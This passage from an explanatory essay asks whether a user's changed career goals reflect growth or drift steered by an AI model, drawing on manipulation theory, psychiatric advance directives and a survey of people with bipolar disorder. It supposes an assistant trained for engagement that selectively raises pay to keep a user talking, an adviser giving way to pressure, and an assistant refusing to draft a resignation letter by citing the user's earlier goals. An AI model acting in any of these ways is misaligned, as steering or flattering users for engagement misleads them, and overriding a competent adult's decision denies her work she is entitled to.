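Pettigrew's approach has a more serious problem as a way to detect drift. An assistant that changed her October score would also change her guess about next year, and so influence two of the three columns. She could give less weight to a self that the assistant had shaped, but she would first need another test to identify that self. The approach is more useful after she has done so, because it gives her a reason not to ignore the January column completely, even if her change of mind was legitimate.

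### Steering with true statements

If the assistant manipulated Lena, that would count against the change, however she feels about it now. But the pay history contains no lies, and she could read every word of the replies, so it isn't obvious what manipulation would mean here.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, examines several definitions:

- **Hidden influence:** This misses some clear cases. An estate agent may bake cookies before a viewing to make a house smell homely, and buyers may know exactly why.
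- **Bypassing reason:** This covers too much, because people reasonably accept a lot of what others tell them without working it out for themselves. It also misses manipulation through charm or peer pressure.
- **Trickery:** This requires an intention to cause a mistake, which an AI system may not have. A website owner who lets software test designs and adopt whichever sells most may also end up with a manipulative page without intending one.

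Klenk prefers a criterion of indifference, under which an influence is manipulative if it aims to have an effect and its method wasn't chosen to reveal reasons to the person. The criterion can apply to a system without a mind, because the system's function can take the place of an intention. If a video site offers the next clip because that keeps people watching, rather than because they have reason to see it, the offer counts as manipulative.

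Under this criterion, the pay history could show either growth or induced drift. The assistant may have mentioned salaries because Lena was tired and underpaid and had good reason to consider both. Or it may have mentioned them because its developers trained it on signals of engagement and replies about pay kept her talking. The transcripts could be identical in both cases. Klenk makes a similar point with the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which might be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

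He suggests comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A large difference would be a sign of indifference. Lena can try a rough version by listing the considerations that bear on her decision, drawn from her January reasons and from what a ward manager and a community nurse tell her, and then counting how often the assistant raised each. If it mentioned pay on 48 evenings and never suggested asking for a change of rota, it left out a reason that a helpful adviser would probably have given a tired nurse.

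The count could mislead her, because the assistant may have been following her lead. It also can't show why the assistant gave the replies it did. The company that built the assistant has better evidence, such as what the training rewarded, though even that may not explain a particular answer. Klenk notes that aims can't be observed directly. He also notes that his criterion might classify all generative AI as manipulative, which would make it useless for separating good uses from bad.

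Manipulation and induced drift can also occur separately. Diana might knowingly choose a trainer that shames her into exercising, and she might be right to do so. An assistant could narrow Lena's attention without aiming to influence her.

### The evidence each test needs

A goal record supplies different amounts of the evidence for these tests:

| Test | Evidence it needs | What the goal record supplies |
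|---|---|---|
| Agreement between January and October | The job judged by both sets of priorities | Nearly all of it |
| Inner coherence | Wants, goals and values at several dates | Most of it, if she recorded them separately |
| Final endorsement | Her later view, preferably after time away from the assistant | Dated answers that would reveal second thoughts |
| Bounded influence | How she would have changed without the assistant | Only how she did change |
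| Christman's test | How the change happened, and a judgment of it that the influence did not shape | The ways of changing her mind that she accepted in January. The chat history supplies much of the rest. |
| Aspiration | A wish for the new value that came before the influence | That wish, if she wrote it down |
| Transformative experience | What she has lived through since January | Dates and short descriptions in the log |
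| Weighing selves | Comparable scores from past, present and future, and a choice of weights | Past and present scores |
| Manipulation | Why the assistant raised some reasons and left out others | A list of reasons to compare with the transcripts |

Lena doesn't need to run all nine tests. Christman's question is the most useful for one person with a page of written goals and a chat history, because it doesn't require a comparison group and it allows for persuasion by good reasons. The agreement check quickly settles the easy cases.

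In the staff-shortage history, both sets of priorities agree, the reasons came from the ward and other nurses, and the assistant played almost no part. The nurse can call that growth with some confidence. In the pay history, her two sets of priorities disagree, and she changed in a way she had said she wouldn't want. That gives her reason to doubt the change, but it doesn't prove that the assistant caused it or that she is wrong about her pay. She could spend a day at the clinic and ask her manager about the rota, then see whether she still wants to leave when the reasons come from sources other than the assistant.

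## Psychiatric advance statements and who decides

Lena has to apply these tests herself, using judgment the assistant may already have influenced. She could instead ask her sister or a careers adviser to decide, or treat the January page as final. Doctors face a harder version of this problem when a psychiatric patient writes instructions while well and rejects them once ill. They have to follow either the instructions or the patient's current wishes.

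Ruth, a hypothetical teacher, has bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression. When she is manic, she stops sleeping, feels wonderful, gives away her savings and refuses treatment. Each time she recovers, she wishes somebody had stopped her. So while she is well, she writes that if she goes three nights without sleep and starts emptying her account, she wants hospital treatment even if she refuses it at the time. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) describes such a statement as advance consent to involuntary admission and treatment. It resembles a precommitment statement, except that other people may be able to enforce it.

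### A Dutch declaration and a British document

In the Netherlands, Ruth could make a *self-binding declaration* under the Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, which is published on the government website Officiële Bekendmakingen. In its part on *Help and information for patients*, the *Mental Health Act 2025* introduces the *advance choice document* for England and Wales, a written statement of someone's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission or treatment.

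| | Dutch self-binding declaration | Advance choice document |
|---|---|---|
| Who helps write it | The clinician responsible for Ruth's care writes it with her. A relative or a patients' adviser can help. | Health bodies arrange information and help as they see fit, including conversations with someone suitably qualified. |
| Who confirms capacity | An independent doctor or another approved expert | Ruth must have capacity, but the section doesn't require anyone to certify it. |
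| What triggers it | The circumstances she described, where compulsory care is needed to prevent serious harm | She lacks capacity for the decision, and clinicians are considering admission or treating her in hospital. |
| How she revokes it | By the same steps as making it | The section sets no procedure. |
| Who reviews it | An independent psychiatrist, a public prosecutor and a court | The clinician in charge, plus a second doctor in some cases |
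| In force? | Yes | Not by July 2026 |

The Dutch Act took effect in 2020. *Wet van 29 september 2021* (Staatsblad, 2021), an amending law, made small changes, such as requiring prosecutors to keep each declaration for a year after it expires. The government has since used Internetconsultatie to consult on another amending bill, so the details may change.

The British Act became law on 18 December 2025, but most of it needs further regulations before it takes effect. In May 2026 the official text of *Advance choice documents* was still labelled "prospective". In July, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* reported no timetable for the parts not yet in force, which include the duties on clinicians described below.

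A Dutch declaration doesn't put Ruth in hospital automatically. The usual route has several steps:

1. A public prosecutor starts preparing a request for compulsory care, often after a clinician applies for one, and passes the declaration to a medical director.
2. Ruth has three days to ask for a chance to write her own plan with her family. The medical director can pause the process for two weeks to let her try, or refuse if the danger is too urgent.
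3. A psychiatrist who is independent of the care provider, and has not treated Ruth for at least a year, examines her and receives the declaration.
4. The prosecutor normally decides within four weeks whether the case meets the legal criteria, and if so asks a court to authorise the care.

A manic person can empty a bank account in far less than four weeks, but a mayor can order emergency care sooner.

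To withdraw the declaration, Ruth would need a new statement of capacity and signatures from herself, her clinician and the medical director. This prevents her from cancelling it at the start of an episode, but it also slows the withdrawal if she changes her mind when she is well.

The British document has less force. Once the new rules start, a clinician deciding on treatment must consider Ruth's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. If she lacks capacity, the clinician must also consider what she would want if she had it, including any relevant statement she wrote while she had capacity. NHS Providers, which represents health service organisations, expects that clinicians will have to give a reason if they don't follow the document. But Ruth's request for treatment against her later will doesn't authorise anyone to detain her.

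A refusal can carry more weight than a request. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, adults can make an advance decision to refuse a treatment, and can withdraw it at any time while they have capacity, even if they don't do so in writing. If Ruth has validly refused a drug in advance, the new rules usually require a clinician who wants to give it to her anyway to show that no suitable alternative exists, or that she has rejected every alternative too. A doctor who is not in charge of her treatment must also consult a nurse and another professional who is neither a nurse nor a doctor, and then certify that the drug is appropriate. Some urgent treatment is exempt.

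### What people with bipolar disorder think

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. In late 2017, 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis took part. When asked whether a self-binding statement was a good idea, 77% said definitely or probably yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no.

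Of these, 565 gave reasons clear enough to analyse. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One supporter who already used such an arrangement wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

Some of the 65 opponents gave more than one objection. About half raised practical problems, including the risk that a plan would be out of date by the time anyone used it. Two in five thought their judgment was still valid when they were ill, and the same share thought that overruling a person was disrespectful or a breach of their rights. One respondent enjoyed being manic and felt that it moved their life on in important ways. Another had a controlling family and found the idea of a permanent commitment daunting.

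The 77% probably overstates support among people with bipolar disorder in general. The charity emailed 20,134 people, and only 5.6% completed the questionnaire or a parallel one for carers. People already interested in advance planning were more likely to answer, and most of those who gave reasons were white British, female and well educated. The question began by telling respondents that some people think such a statement is a good idea, then asked about respecting a care plan that someone no longer agrees with during an episode. It did not mention force, so someone could agree and still not want a court to order an injection.

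However, the support did not come only from people unfamiliar with compulsory treatment. Of the 193 people who gave reasons and had been detained at least once, 165 (85%) were in favour, compared with 80% of the rest.

Many of these people drew on episodes they had lived through. Ruth has seen her judgment change and recover several times, so she knows which version of herself she trusts and what the warning signs look like. Lena has never been talked out of nursing and then regretted it, and a hundred evenings of conversation about pay produce no warning sign as clear as three nights without sleep.

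### Dworkin, Dresser and the happy patient

The best-known philosophical dispute over earlier instructions concerns dementia, in which people do not regain their earlier selves. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student had described her as remarkably happy, spending her days painting, leafing through mystery novels and eating peanut butter sandwiches. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. Suppose she then catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

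Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole. Her earlier view is therefore the only one there is, and ignoring it would violate what Dworkin calls her *precedent autonomy*.

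Rebecca Dresser, a specialist in medical law and ethics, disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that the person who would die is Margo as she is now, who is enjoying herself. The younger Margo could not know what dementia would be like for her, and may have imagined something much worse. A competent patient who refuses treatment can reconsider after learning more, but Margo can't. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a consistent shape. And if dementia has changed Margo enough, it is unclear why her earlier wishes should govern her at all.

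The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, rather than merely want them, even when they need help to act on those values. In her view, these patients' present values deserve respect, so Dworkin's case for the document applies only to patients who have lost the ability to value things.

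The British Act requires clinicians to consider both past and present wishes without ranking them, so it adopts neither Dworkin's view nor Dresser's. Ruth's case is easier than Margo's because Ruth will probably recover. Overruling her for a few weeks protects her, and she will soon be able to judge whether it was right.

Dworkin and Dresser would reach the same answer in Lena's case. Dworkin, who is known for defending earlier instructions, gives the earlier decision authority because the patient has since lost the ability to make a new one. Lena still has that ability, so on his view her October decision replaces her January one.

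### What Lena can borrow

Under English law, people have the capacity to make a particular decision if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to weigh it up, and communicate a choice. An unwise choice is not enough to show that they lack capacity. In October, Lena can explain what she would earn at the clinic and what she would miss about the ward. The assistant may have skewed her attention towards pay, but she still has the capacity to make the decision.

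Lena's page therefore gives nobody the authority to override her. Her sister can't withdraw Lena's resignation. If the assistant refuses to draft the resignation letter because her January page rated the ward at 6, it is treating a competent adult as though she were unable to decide for herself. It could reasonably ask whether she wants to reread the page first, if she had requested that reminder.

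A user can also become seriously ill during months of conversation, and a goal record is not designed for that. Someone with a history like Ruth's should write a psychiatric advance statement with their care team. The goal record might still help a clinician learn what the person valued when well.

Lena can borrow some features of the two laws for the voluntary rules on her page:

- **Observable circumstances:** "Before I hand in my notice" is a clear trigger. "If I stop being myself" would leave her arguing about whether it had happened.
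- **An end date:** A Dutch declaration has to state how long it is valid. Lena's two-week wait could expire on 31 December unless she renews it.
- **People to contact:** The declaration names relatives or friends to call when the trigger occurs, much as Lena's rule already names her sister.
- **An outside reviewer:** The Dutch psychiatrist must not have treated the patient for a year. Likewise, Lena should not rely on a reviewer who helped to change her mind, which rules out the assistant.

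Lena should not copy the Dutch rule for withdrawal. Ruth needs that rule because her illness can make her cancel the treatment she wanted. If Lena needed two other people's signatures to drop a rule about her career, their delay or disapproval could stop her. She should be able to drop it by adding a dated line to her revision log.

### Six possible judges

Lena still has to decide whose opinion to seek and how much weight to give it. Each candidate in the table has different information, and most have some reason to prefer one answer.

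| Possible judge | Information available | Conflict of interest or other weakness | Reasonable role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena in October | What she feels now and what has happened since January | She may be defending a view she absorbed from the assistant. | Makes the decision |
| Her January instructions | What she wanted then, and why | They have no stake in the result, but contain nothing she has learned since. | Evidence |
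| Her sister | Years of knowing her, and how she talks now | She wants Lena to stay in town. | Asks questions and describes changes |
| A careers adviser or therapist | How similar decisions have turned out for other people | They may know her only from a few sessions, and may earn more if she keeps coming. | Gives a second opinion |
| The assistant | Its conversations with her, and the January page if she shared it | It may have caused the change, and its training may reward pleasing her. | Points out differences, if she asks |
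| The company that provides it | How it trained the assistant, and patterns across many users | It earns money from her use and could face blame for harm. | Publishes evidence and gives her access to her data |

Even if the assistant has swayed Lena, none of the other five is better placed to decide, because none has both better information than hers and freedom from the assistant's influence. Her sister hears mostly what Lena tells her, a careers adviser may never see the ward, and the company could measure only the assistant's average effect.

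How much harm a mistake could do also matters. If nobody overrules them, Ruth may lose her savings or her life before she recovers, while Lena may spend a year in a job she likes less and can probably return to ward nursing. For Lena, advice from someone who knows her is a proportionate safeguard.

*Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, describes a study in which people with serious mental illness could either write instructions or name someone to decide for them. Of these, 76% chose written instructions, including everyone with bipolar disorder, mainly because they wanted to use their own experience to stay in control of the illness. This gives Lena another reason not to let her sister have a veto, though it doesn't show that written instructions lead to better decisions.

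A professional is most useful when Lena's question goes beyond her own preferences. A careers adviser may know how often nurses return to wards after a year in a clinic, and a therapist may recognise exhaustion that she has mistaken for a change in values. She should bring both sets of answers in her own words, without the assistant's summary of her situation.

### Letting the assistant point out a difference

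An assistant could point out a discrepancy without deciding what it means. If Lena had shared her page, the assistant might write, "In January you wrote that you like working out what a frightened patient needs. This month you have asked about pay on nine evenings and haven't mentioned patients. Do you want to look at this?"

The case for such a message is partly practical. The assistant can search months of text in seconds, and it is available when Lena starts drafting a resignation letter, while her sister may be asleep and the page is in a drawer. Lena may also forget her review, just as journals and readers often failed to compare published trials with their registered plans. Sharma and colleagues similarly proposed that assistants check in with users periodically.

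Asking users about a change is also safer than ruling on it, because many changes will be legitimate. Suppose that among 100 changes in users' goals, 10 are induced drift and 90 are legitimate. An assistant flags 8 of the 10 and 36 of the 90, so only 8 of its 44 flags (18%) are correct. If the assistant asks about each flagged change, the 36 mistakes take people a few minutes each. If it rules on them instead, it tells 36 people that a sound change of mind was not their own, and some may go back to a goal they had good reason to drop. These numbers are invented, but any detector will produce many false alarms if drift is much rarer than ordinary change.

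There are also good arguments against the message. The assistant needs the January page to write it, and that makes Lena's October answers less independent. The assistant also has to choose which differences to mention, and that choice can steer her as easily as the replies about pay did. An assistant whose training rewards long conversations might mention that she has lost interest in nursing but omit that she has stopped confiding in her colleagues, even if nobody deliberately programmed it to.

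The wording can also do harm, since a question that assumes pay has become important to Lena could help make it so. A month without messages could also mislead her into thinking that all is well. In Kelley and Riedl's simulations, an adviser that knew the user's goal still gave way under pressure, so she can't assume that the assistant would keep noticing.

We found no study that tests whether such messages help people recognise drift. Until one does, Lena can get most of the benefit from a different program with its memory switched off. After writing her October answers and comparing the pages herself, she can paste in both sets and ask for a list of every difference, with the two passages quoted side by side and no explanation or advice. She can then check that list against her own to see which differences each one missed.

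If she prefers that her usual assistant point out differences, she should set the dates in advance and ask it to quote her exact words from both times. She should also be able to dismiss the message without giving a reason, and the assistant should then help with the resignation letter as it would with any other.
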